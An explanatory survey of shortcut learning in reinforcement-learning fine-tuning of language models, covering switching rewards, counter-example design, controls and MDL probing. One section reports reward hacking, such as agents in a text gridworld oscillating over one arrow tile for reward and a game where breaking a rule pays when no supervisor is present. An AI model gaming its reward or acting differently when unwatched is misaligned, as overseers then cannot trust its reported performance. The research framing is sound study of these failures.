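# Shortcut learning in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

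## What a shortcut is in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training many language models. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring function gives each response a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Shortcut learning occurs when the model learns a rule that earns the reward in training but is not the rule its developers intended. The two rules lead to different responses only on kinds of prompts that training did not include.

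Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) give a small example of a shortcut in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They put a short label in front of the opening words of film reviews. The model earns reward for continuing with positive text if the label contains "film", and with negative text if it contains "movie". In the simplest version of the training data, the only labels are "A film review:" and "Movie review:", so "film" always follows the article "A" and "movie" never does. A model that learns to write positive text after "film" earns full reward, but so does one that learns to write positive text after "A" and ignores the noun. If both models are given the label "Film review:", without the article, the first writes positive text and the second writes negative text.

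### How training on rewards works

During pre-training, which comes before fine-tuning, the model learns from a large body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It can then assign a probability to any response $y$ to a prompt $x$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the pre-trained model as a *policy*, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions or, here, to responses.

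Fine-tuning then runs in a loop, which *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The trainer draws a prompt, samples one or more responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make better-scoring responses more probable. It then repeats these steps with the updated policy. The trainer never shows the model a correct response, so the model can learn only from responses it happens to produce. Clay and colleagues demonstrated this by rewarding several models for producing a particular line from a film. Qwen2-7B produced the line in about 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-8B had never produced it in 10,000 samples before training, and its rate stayed at zero afterwards.

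Left alone, the loop can pull a model a long way from fluent language. Ziegler and colleagues restrained it by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the score, $\rho$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the penalty is about $2.3\beta$. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which their scoring model was reliable. In their style tasks, where the score covered style alone, they also relied on it to keep the text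 coherent and on topic.

Two algorithms for the update step recur in this field. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each action, which in a language model means each token, PPO estimates an *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than a separately learned value function predicted. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. Because several unrestrained updates on one batch of samples can ruin a policy, PPO gives no further credit for a change once an action's probability has moved more than a set fraction, such as 20%, from its old value. This limit is called clipping. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The negative average was mainly due to a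 very bad result on one task.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Because each response is judged only against the others in its group, GRPO usually draws many more samples per prompt than PPO does, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes; the original experiments drew 64. GRPO keeps the penalty for drift but moves it from the reward into the training loss.

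### The switching reward

Cruz and colleagues describe the film case, and others like it, with a reward that switches on one property of the prompt. Call that property the *target feature* and write $t(x)=1$ when it is present in prompt $x$ and $t(x)=0$ when it is absent. The reward for response $y$ is then

$$R(x,y) = t(x)\,R_1(x,y) + \bigl(1 - t(x)\bigr)\,R_0(x,y)$$

where neither $R_0$ nor $R_1$ depends on $t$. Because $t(x)$ is always 1 or 0, one of the two terms drops out: $R_1$ alone scores the response when the target feature is present, and $R_0$ alone when it is absent. In the film case $t$ is the presence of the word "film", $R_1$ is a score for how positive the text is, and $R_0$ is the same score with its sign reversed. (Cruz and colleagues rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1.) A *spurious feature* $s$ is a property that usually accompanies the target feature in training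 but does not decide the reward. The article "A" is one, and it appears nowhere in the formula. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that relies on $s$ in place of $t$.

If $s(x)=t(x)$ on every training prompt, the reward cannot determine which rule the model learns. A policy that follows $t$ and an otherwise identical policy that follows $s$ give the same probabilities to the same responses on every training prompt, so their expected rewards are equal. Their penalties for drift are also equal, because the penalty depends only on those probabilities. Changing $\beta$ or using a more accurate scoring function does not change this. If the model learns one rule rather than the other, the cause is its starting state and the path that the updates take from there.

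Real training data usually include some *counter-examples*, prompts such as "A movie review:" on which the intended rule and the shortcut call for different responses. But if only 1% of the training prompts are counter-examples and rewards run from 0 to 1, the shortcut lowers average reward by at most 0.01, which is easy to miss on a noisy training curve. For an agent that uses tools, a shortcut may not reduce reward at all. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can run a needless web search, ignore the result and still answer correctly.

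The same problem occurs in image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images of this kind well, but did no better than guessing on images where position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to go by position. At least three rules fit the training images, since the stars and moons differed in shape, position and number of white pixels (the moons are smaller).

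The usual test on held-out data cannot distinguish the three rules, because held-out images from the same source contain the same coincidence. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that only test data that differ systematically from the training data can tell such rules apart. The same argument applies to rewards, so a high average reward on a thousand new prompts that all begin "A film review:" or "Movie review:" is no evidence of which rule the model follows.

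They add in a footnote that the network in the toy example was fully connected, meaning that it had separate weights for each position in the image. A convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere, could not have taken the shortcut, even on the same images. This matters for predicting shortcuts because how readily a learner can use position is a property of the learner, which one might hope to measure beforehand.

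### Reward hacking, faulty reward models and random rewards

Geirhos and colleagues use the word "shortcut" broadly. They include *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a flaw in the reward, and cite an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. The switching reward illustrates a narrower sense, in which the reward is not at fault. It gives the right score on every prompt, including those left out of training, whereas a reward that can be hacked gives high scores to the wrong behaviour.

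*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) shows the difference by tracking two scores. The *observed* reward is what training maximises, and the *hidden* reward measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao turned a set of small grid-based games into text and trained Qwen2.5 models on them with GRPO. In one game, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their observed reward settled at about +22 while the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with roughly +50 for completing laps. The 14-billion-parameter run stopped before it had fully converged. None of the models had shown such a gap before training.

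Boat Race does not fit the definition perfectly, because an agent that completed laps would also have collected more observed reward, up to about 50 by the paper's estimate. The models never sampled a full lap, so they never received that higher reward. Absent Supervisor, another of the games, fits better. In it, a short route crosses a forbidden tile, and the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, so breaking the rule earns more observed reward when the supervisor is absent.

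One can distinguish reward hacking from shortcut learning by scoring the trained model with the true objective on the training prompts. A model that has hacked its reward does badly on them, while a model that has learned a shortcut does well until the prompts change. The two problems also need different fixes, since a better reward function won't fix a shortcut if the old one was correct and the training prompts stay the same.

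When the reward comes from a *reward model*, a second network that learns to predict human judgments, that network can also pick up a shortcut. It might score responses by some surface property that tended to go with the ones people preferred. Ziegler and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to summarise articles using 60,000 human comparisons. The results were what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. The human labelers preferred these summaries to reference summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Some labelers may have checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The other explanation doesn't involve a shortcut by the labelers: copying is an easy way to be accurate, and nobody had told them to mark it down.

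If the suspicion is right, the labelers took the shortcut and the reward model learned it from them. Either way, the score is flawed, and a policy that exploits it is reward hacking in the sense above. Here the misleading property belongs to the response, whereas in the film case it belongs to the prompt.

Despite the name, "spurious rewards" are different again. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) uses the term for rewards that do not reflect the quality of the reasoning: random rewards, rewards for format alone, or rewards for wrong answers. Here "spurious" describes the reward itself, and no feature of the prompt need be involved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also applies the term to flawed signals that arise by accident and lead to reward hacking. Interest in the subject began with a surprising result from Shao and colleagues in 2025. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises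 it, training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 21.4 percentage points, while training on correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

Researchers still disagree about why. Some suspect that the model had seen the test problems in pre-training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards gave steady improvement and random rewards gave little or none. Others point to PPO-style clipping, which may amplify the model's existing behaviors, or to the strength of the model.

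Clay and colleagues found that the choice of prompts also matters. Random rewards helped the Qwen model when it was trained on 100 mathematics prompts, but had little effect or did harm with 10,000 assorted ones. A version of OLMo 3 trained on 100 mathematics prompts, however, fell from 86% to about 32% on a set of school-level problems. Random rewards can also help models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that an OLMo-2 checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% under random rewards, on prompts made of random tokens plus an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

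The dispute is about what a model does when the reward carries no information about which answer is right, but a shortcut arises when the reward is informative about almost everything and leaves one choice open. Still, in all the explanations, the starting model determines whatever the reward does not.

### The two hypotheses

Cruz and colleagues test two hypotheses for predicting whether a model will learn the shortcut or the intended behavior when the reward allows either. Both hypotheses come from earlier work by Lovering and colleagues on supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains on correct labels.

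The *extractability hypothesis* holds that the fine-tuned policy relies more on features that the pre-trained model can easily learn to detect. Extractability depends on both the feature and the model, and human intuition predicts it poorly. For example, it is not obvious whether GPT-2 detects the word "film" more easily than an initial "A". If the "A" is easier, the hypothesis predicts that a model trained only on "A film review:" and "Movie review:" will rely more on the "A", even though both features predict the reward equally well.

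The *evidence hypothesis* is that the larger the share of counter-examples in the training data, the less likely the model is to end up with the shortcut. In the film case, the counter-examples would be added prompts labelled "A movie review:", on which a model that follows the article writes praise and scores badly. Together, the hypotheses imply that the harder the target feature is to detect relative to the spurious one, the more counter-examples it should take to make the model rely on the target feature.

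Cruz and colleagues report evidence for both in GPT-2, but neither was guaranteed to hold when training uses rewards instead of labels. Supervised training supplies the right answer with each counter-example. Reinforcement learning does not, so the model has to write something negative after "A movie review:" before the reward can favour it.

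## Building a test that separates the intended rule from the shortcut

A model that follows the word "film" and a model that follows the article "A" write different text only after certain labels, so a test has to include those labels. It also has to rule out other reasons for a wrong answer, such as the model never having learned the task. Cruz and colleagues use a design that Lovering, Jha and colleagues built for supervised fine-tuning in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021).

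To build the test, the experimenter chooses a target feature and a spurious feature, and sorts prompts into four groups according to which of the two they contain. The experimenter then sets the share of training prompts that will be counter-examples, holds out test prompts from all four groups, and runs control experiments.

### Choosing the features and sorting the prompts

Each feature has to be something a program can check, and each must be able to occur without the other. In the film case, with "film" as $t$ and the article "A" as $s$, the four groups have these labels:

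- **both**: "A film review:"
- **neither**: "Movie review:"
- **s-only**: "A movie review:"
- **t-only**: "Film review:"

The reward should also differ sharply between the rules. If $R_0$ and $R_1$ favoured similar text, a model could follow the wrong feature and lose almost no reward, and the test would have little to measure.

In the film labels, the noun is lowercase when the article is present and capitalized when it is absent, so the test cannot separate reliance on the article from reliance on the capital. More seriously, the capitalized "Film" appears only in the t-only group, which Cruz and colleagues leave out of training. GPT-2 uses different tokens for "Film" at the start of a text and "film" after a space. A model that writes criticism after "Film review:" may have learned to follow the article, or it may have failed to connect the new token with the familiar one.

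Another of their tasks avoids this. The label begins with a score out of ten, which is the target feature, and the other feature is whether the word "review" follows it, as in "8/10 review:" versus "8/10:". Cruz and colleagues suggest that this may be their only task in which both features are confined to specific tokens at specific positions.

### Fixing the share of counter-examples

Cruz and colleagues train on three of the four groups. A share $p$ of the training prompts is s-only, and the other two groups divide the rest equally:

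$$\text{s-only} = p, \qquad \text{both} = \text{neither} = \frac{1-p}{2}$$

Their film-review training sets contain 24,576 prompts. At $p=0.05$, about 1,229 prompts are labelled "A movie review:" and about 11,674 have each of the other two labels.

Other papers describe their data by how often the spurious feature comes with the target feature. Call that share $c$. In the film case it is the fraction of labels with "A" that also contain "film":

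$$c = \frac{\text{both}}{\text{both}+\text{s-only}} = \frac{(1-p)/2}{(1-p)/2 + p} = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

Solving for $p$ gives $p=(1-c)/(1+c)$. Cruz and colleagues do not report this conversion or the figures in the following table, which are calculated from their formula. The last two columns give the share of training prompts on which a model would respond correctly by following the article and by always writing negative text, respectively.

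| $p$ | s-only prompts | both, and neither (each) | $c$ | Correct if it follows "A" | Correct if always negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12,288 | 1.00 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 246 | 12,165 | 0.98 | 99% | 50.5% |
| 0.05 | 1,229 | 11,674 | 0.90 | 95% | 52.5% |
| 0.10 | 2,458 | 11,059 | 0.82 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.20 | 4,915 | 9,830 | 0.67 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 12,288 | 6,144 | 0.33 | 50% | 75% |

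The conversion makes studies comparable. Lovering and colleagues were motivated by a well-known dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. When all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first, the right label was "entailment" 90% of the time. In Cruz and colleagues' composition, that corresponds to $p\approx0.053$. Yang and colleagues trained their tool-using agent at values of $c$, which they call the correlation, from 100% down to 50%. A value of 80% corresponds to $p\approx0.11$, and 50% to $p\approx0.33$.

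The conversion holds only if the training data contain no t-only prompts and the both and neither groups are equal in size. Suppose an experimenter instead starts with equal numbers of "A film review:" and "Movie review:" and moves the article from a fifth of the film prompts to the same number of movie prompts. Then $c$ is again 80%, but the training set is 10% s-only and 10% t-only. Yang and colleagues give $c$ without a full breakdown of the groups, and either construction would fit the value they report. The difference matters because, as the next two subsections show, t-only prompts rule out a wrong rule that s-only prompts cannot.

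Raising $p$ also makes the target feature rarer. At $p=0.5$, only a quarter of the training prompts contain "film", so a model that ignores the label and always writes negative text is right on 75% of them, while a model that uses the shortcut of following the article is right on 50%. The two strategies earn equal reward at $p=1/3$. Above that, a model can earn more reward by switching from the shortcut to always writing negative text, without learning anything about "film".

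### What each rule does on the test prompts

The test set should contain equal numbers of prompts from all four groups, taken from reviews that the model did not see in training. Lovering and colleagues used 1,000 test examples per group for their artificial tasks. Ideally, each review opening should appear with all four labels in front of it. The scoring model in Cruz and colleagues' experiments scores the prompt and response together, so a warm opening may raise the score whatever the model adds. Using the same openings in every group keeps this effect equal across the groups.

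New reviews alone may not be enough when the prompts come from a template. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on generated sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. They used different templates for the test sentences, and where a feature depended on particular words, they left some of those words out of training and used them in the test. Otherwise a classifier could have succeeded by recognising a template or memorising keywords. They also used the new templates to build test sentences on which both rules gave the same answer. If a model fails on these, it hasn't generalised to the new templates, so its answers on the other test sentences are weak evidence of which rule it uses. For the film case, the equivalent would be new wordings of the "both" and "neither" labels.

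The next table shows the response each candidate rule would produce. The entries follow from the rules' definitions, not from an experiment.

| Rule the model follows | both: "A film review:" | neither: "Movie review:" | s-only: "A movie review:" | t-only: "Film review:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$: positive after "film" | positive | negative | negative | positive |
| $s$: positive after "A" | positive | negative | positive (wrong) | negative (wrong) |
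| $t$ and $s$: positive only if both are present | positive | negative | negative | negative (wrong) |
| $t$ or $s$: positive if either is present | positive | negative | positive (wrong) | positive |
| Always negative | negative (wrong) | negative | negative | negative (wrong) |
| Always positive | positive | positive (wrong) | positive (wrong) | positive |

No single column identifies the intended rule. Adding counter-examples should ideally lead to high reward on s-only prompts, but a model following "$t$ and $s$" or "always negative" would earn it too. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, similarly matched candidate rules to a small classifier's errors. They warn that testing only on the kind of example just added to training will probably overstate the gain.

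Averaging across groups hides the same distinctions. Warstadt and colleagues score each model by the Matthews correlation between its answers and the correct labels on a mixture of $s$-only and $t$-only sentences. A model that follows the grammatical rule scores 1, and one that follows the superficial rule scores −1. A model that follows "$t$ and $s$" answers no to every sentence in that mixture, while one that follows "$t$ or $s$" always answers yes. Because each gives a constant answer, both score 0 by the usual convention, although the first is wrong on the $t$-only sentences and the second on the $s$-only sentences.

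Real policies also earn average rewards between those in the table's rows. A language model samples its responses, so it may write positive text after "Film review:" 60% of the time, which gives that group a middling average reward. The table gives the extremes to compare the four measured rewards against.

### The rule that counter-examples cannot remove

In the table, "$t$" and "$t$ and $s$" differ only in the t-only column. Cruz and colleagues train on no t-only prompts, so every training prompt that contains "film" also has the article. The two rules therefore produce the same response to every training prompt and receive the same reward, whatever the value of $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.05 to 0.5 adds about 11,000 prompts labelled "A movie review:", but a model that writes positive text only after "A film" is right on all of them.

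One can also count the rules that remain. Two features define four groups, and a rule can give either answer in each, which makes 16 possible rules. If $p=0$, training settles the answers for the both and neither groups only, and four rules earn full reward: $t$, $s$, "$t$ and $s$" and "$t$ or $s$". Any $p$ above 0 also settles the answer for s-only prompts, which eliminates $s$ and "$t$ or $s$". Two rules are left, and only a t-only prompt can separate them. (This derivation, like the arithmetic above, does not come from the papers.)

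Experimenters had reasons to leave t-only prompts out. Lovering and colleagues assume that the spurious feature sometimes occurs alone in training but the target feature never does. They consider this realistic because datasets always contain superficial cues, such as telltale words or habits of the people who wrote the examples. Earlier attempts to correct models also added s-only examples.

T-only examples can also be hard to make, as Jha and colleagues explain using the entailment task. A template can easily generate thousands of sentence pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning, such as "man bites dog" and "dog bites man". But human writers probably have to produce the pairs in which one sentence implies the other without shared words. In some tasks, it may be impossible to separate the meaning of a sentence from every cue in its wording.

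This difficulty also affected the tests. In their natural-language tasks, Lovering and colleagues had no $t$-only test examples. They found the lowest value of $p$ at which a model's F-score, a measure of accuracy, exceeded 0.99, and treated this as the amount of evidence the model needed to infer that "$t$ alone" predicts the label. But the test covered only the other three groups, where a model that follows "$t$ and $s$" also scores perfectly. The result therefore shows that the models stopped relying on the spurious feature alone, which is a weaker claim than that they learned to rely on $t$ alone.

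The t-only group is easy to build for artificial data, and experiments on such data show the problem. Jha and colleagues trained their classifier on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, and the hardest target feature was a number appearing twice in a row. They began with 200,000 examples divided between the "both" and "neither" groups, then added up to 100,000 each of s-only and t-only examples. With 0 or 10 t-only examples in training, no quantity of s-only examples changed the error on t-only sequences. For the two hardest target features, adding s-only examples could bring accuracy to 100% on the other three groups but never to a high level on t-only, which is the pattern in the "$t$ and $s$" row.

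Some models learn the intended rule without t-only examples. In one of Lovering and colleagues' experiments, the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is as easy to detect as a 2. Once 0.1% of the training examples were s-only, the classifier made no errors, even on the t-only group. The training data allowed both rules, so the classifier's own bias must have determined which one it learned.

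A learner might also follow no rule of this kind and instead classify new cases by their resemblance to past examples. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) tests for this by showing a learner every value of two features and then having it classify a new combination. A learner that has inferred a rule applies it, while one that goes by resemblance has no preference, because the new case is equally close to both categories. "Film review:" is such a case because it shares its noun with "A film review:" and its missing article with "Movie review:". Middling reward on t-only prompts might therefore come from a policy that goes by resemblance. Cruz and colleagues raise a related possibility, that some of their models treated the three training groups as separate cases and had learned nothing they could apply to a fourth.

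Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with examples that contradicted the superficial rule, in pairs of one t-only and one s-only example. At 0.1% of 10,000 sentences, that is about five of each. The rule "$t$ and $s$" gets even these few t-only examples wrong, but the resulting loss is small and a model may not respond to it.

In the film case, a developer who simply wants the model to follow "film" should add "Film review:" to the training prompts. Leaving it out makes sense in an experiment on how models generalise to a combination they have never seen.

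### Controls

Experimenters should also run the test on the starting model, because it may already respond to the features. GPT-2 tends to write positive text about films, so it would do fairly well on the "both" and "t-only" groups without any training on rewards. Cruz and colleagues therefore started from a version already trained on film reviews, which they describe as unbiased. Spurious features can also affect a model's accuracy before training. When Yang and colleagues put the tag "[CODE]" in front of factual questions, their untrained model's accuracy rose from 25.4% to 46.0%. An experimenter who tested only after training might have attributed that difference to the training.

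Yang and colleagues also trained on the same questions without the spurious feature, which they call the cue, and then tested with and without the cue. If the cue changes the model's behaviour as much after this training as after the main run, the pairing of cue and reward did not cause the change. For the film labels, the same control would be to train on "Film review:" and "Movie review:" and add the article only in the test.

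*The target feature alone.* A model that fails on t-only prompts may be unable to learn the target feature under any conditions. To check this, the experimenter trains it on data in which no spurious feature competes with the target. Lovering and colleagues ran this control on 20 feature pairs, and the pre-trained models BERT and T5 got more than 99% accuracy on all of them. A network built on GloVe, an older set of word vectors, passed that mark on only 11 pairs, which partly explains why its main results were less clear. If a model scored below 0.7 on a feature by itself, Warstadt and colleagues dropped its results for every task that used the feature. With the film labels, the run without the article can also serve as this control, since it shows whether the model can learn to respond to the noun.

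One control swaps the cue to the other task, so that the spurious feature accompanies the opposite reward and the training labels become "A movie review:" and "Film review:". If a model picks up the article when it goes with positive text but not when it goes with negative text, correlation alone cannot explain the shortcut. Yang and colleagues needed this control because their agent learned a shortcut for one tool and not the other. The cues for the second tool might have suited it poorly, or the agent might not have learned the task that required that tool.

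Cruz and colleagues made a different swap by exchanging the roles of the two features. In one task, the target feature is whether the first 11 tokens contain an even number of spaces, and the spurious feature is a hyphen at the start. In a second task, the hyphen determines the reward and the space count is spurious. They chose the space count because GPT-2 can hardly detect it. If the model follows the hyphen in both tasks, the hyphen's ease of detection explains this better than the reward does.

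The choice of which runs to keep can also affect the result. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that earned low reward on the neither group because they judged that training had not reached a good policy. This excludes a model that always writes positive text, but a model that always writes negative text earns full reward on "Movie review:" and passes. Checking reward on the both group as well would catch it. Results also vary by chance between runs. Lovering and colleagues repeated each training run with three random seeds. Yang and colleagues used one, so a small difference between two of their conditions could be noise.

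## Measuring how easily a model detects each feature

Using the extractability hypothesis requires measuring extractability before fine-tuning. Researchers usually do this with a *probe*, a classifier that learns to predict from a model's internal activations whether the input has some property. To probe GPT-2 for the article "A" in the film labels, an experimenter would run many reviews through the model, record its activations, and train a small classifier on them to distinguish "A movie review:" from "Movie review:".

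A probe's accuracy on new inputs, the obvious way to score it, can be misleading. Voita and Titov (2020) demonstrate this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* using ELMo, an early pre-trained language model. They trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech and, as a control, another to predict a random tag assigned to each word in the vocabulary. ELMo could not have learned the random tags in pre-training, so the probe had to memorise them. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probes reached 93.7% accuracy on parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags, which would suggest that ELMo encodes the random tags better.

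Voita and Titov instead measured *minimum description length* (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels using a probe. Fewer bits mean the property is easier to detect. On the same layer, the parts of speech took 173 kilobits and the random tags took 302. One layer up, the parts of speech took 96 kilobits and the random tags took 515, although the probe accuracies were only a few points apart (97.5% and 91.9%).

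### Counting the bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same list of prompts, but only the sender knows which ones contain the feature. The sender has to transmit one label per prompt, 1 for present and 0 for absent. With no other information, each label takes one bit to send.

A probe can reduce the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. If it gives the correct label a probability of $q$, an efficient code can transmit that label in $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is the probe's log-loss on the label. The label takes one bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at 0.9. If the probe is confidently wrong and gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01, the label takes 6.6 bits.

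The receiver needs the same probe, and transmitting its parameters would also cost bits. The *online code* avoids this as follows:

1. The sender transmits a first block of labels at one bit each.
2. Both sides train the same probe on that block, with the same random seed, so they end up with identical probes.
3. The sender uses the probe to transmit the next block, and pays its log-loss on those labels.
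4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels remain.

The transmission is hypothetical. In practice, the experimenter trains a series of probes on increasingly large parts of the data and adds up their losses. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step.

Write $z_i$ for the label of prompt $x_i$, $n_1 < n_2 < \dots < n_S$ for the number of labels sent by the end of each block, and $q_k$ for the probabilities from the probe trained on the first $n_k$ labels. Then

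$$\text{MDL} = n_1 - \sum_{k=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=n_k+1}^{n_{k+1}} \log_2 q_k(z_i \mid x_i)$$

The first term is the code length of the first block, and the double sum gives the code length of all the later blocks. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so the minus sign before the double sum makes that code length positive or zero.

Here is an invented example with 1,600 labels.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Easy feature: bits per label | Easy feature: total bits | Hard feature: bits per label | Hard feature: total bits |
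|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| next 100 | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 1.00 | 100 |
| next 200 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.90 | 180 |
| next 400 | 400 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.60 | 240 |
| last 800 | 800 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.20 | 160 |
| **All 1,600** | | | **146** | | **780** |

*Relative extractability* is MDL(s) divided by MDL(t). A ratio above 1 means the target feature is easier to detect than the spurious one. If the easy feature is the target, the ratio is 780/146, or about 5.3. If the easy feature is the spurious one, the ratio is 146/780, or about 0.19, and the hypothesis predicts a shortcut.

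By the last block, accuracy might not distinguish the two features. A probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.87 has perfect accuracy, but still needs 0.2 bits to encode each label. MDL also includes the bits from earlier blocks, where the probe for the hard feature was still close to guessing, so it roughly corresponds to the area under a learning curve.

### Which prompts the probe compares

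The experimenter varies the feature being measured and holds the other fixed, so that the probe cannot succeed by detecting the wrong feature. To calculate MDL(s), Lovering and colleagues trained the probe to distinguish s-only examples from examples with neither feature, so the target feature was always absent. For MDL(t), they trained it to distinguish s-only examples from examples with both features, so the spurious feature was always present. Cruz and colleagues used the same comparisons and averaged the results over five random seeds.

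With the film labels, MDL(s) is therefore measured on "A movie review:" and "Movie review:", and MDL(t) on "A film review:" and "A movie review:". The flaws in these labels also affect the probes. The probe for s can use the capital letter instead of the article. The data for the t probe never includes "Film" at the start of a label, so MDL(t) may not reflect how easily GPT-2 detects the noun in the t-only group.

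Comparing t-only with neither would measure MDL(t) more directly, but t-only examples are often unavailable. Lovering and colleagues checked the substitute on artificial data, where they could make both comparisons. The two methods ranked four target features in the same order of difficulty. The values were close for three features, but for the hardest, the direct comparison gave 607 kilobits and the substitute gave 398.

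Whereas Voita and Titov froze the language model and trained only a small classifier on its activations, Lovering and colleagues trained every parameter of the model as part of the probe. Their method measures how quickly the whole model can learn to detect a feature, even if its activations do not yet represent the feature clearly. That is probably closer to what matters in fine-tuning, which also changes the whole model.

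### How well the measure predicted supervised fine-tuning

Lovering and colleagues first tested the measure on sequences of ten numbers, which a small recurrent network (an LSTM) classified. The spurious feature, the presence of the number 2, had an MDL of about 0.4 kilobits. One target feature, the presence of the number 1, had an MDL of 0.29 kilobits, which gives a ratio of about 1.26. The other three target features involved repeated numbers and had MDLs between 176 and 398 kilobits, so their ratios were 0.002 or less.

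The classifier behaved as the ratios predicted. It needed very few s-only examples to learn to use the number 1, but when the target was whether the first number equals the last, it still made errors even when s-only examples made up a large part of the training data. The test is coarse, though, because it compares one easy target with three very hard ones and none in between.

The main test used 20 feature pairs in English sentences generated by grammars. Pre-trained models learned to classify each sentence as grammatical or not. The target feature was whether the sentence obeyed a particular rule, such as subject-verb agreement. The spurious features included sentence length, tense, and the presence of certain words. In one task, grammatical training sentences always had a singular noun just before the verb, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman." The s-only version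 changes "wound" to "wounds", which makes the sentence ungrammatical because the subject is the plural "teachers".

For each pair, Lovering and colleagues began with 2,000 training examples divided between the "both" and "neither" groups, and made 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the data s-only. They then found the evidence threshold, the lowest of these rates at which the model's F-score exceeded 0.99. If the hypotheses hold, pairs with higher ratios should have lower thresholds, giving a negative rank correlation.

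| Model | MDL(t) alone | MDL(s) alone | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

The correlation with the ratio was negative for every model. When the ratio was high, the pre-trained models often learned the right rule without any s-only examples.

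MDL(t) alone predicted the threshold poorly, and for GPT-2 not at all. This makes the result less trivial than it may seem, because fine-tuning and the probe for MDL(t) both require telling "both" from "s-only" examples, so features that take the probe longer should also take fine-tuning longer. How easily the model detects the competing feature mattered more. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the ratio predicted the threshold hardly any better than MDL(s) alone, so the evidence that one needs to compare the two features comes mainly from BERT and T5.

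The weakest correlation in the table, −0.50, is for GPT-2, which Cruz and colleagues later trained on rewards. With 20 pairs, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about 0.45 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so this one only just passes. The test is also too lenient here because the pairs are not independent. They are variations on three grammatical rules, and most of their spurious features are the same few types. The thresholds are also rough. At 2,000 examples, the two lowest nonzero steps are about 2 and 20 s-only examples, and any threshold between them is recorded as 20.

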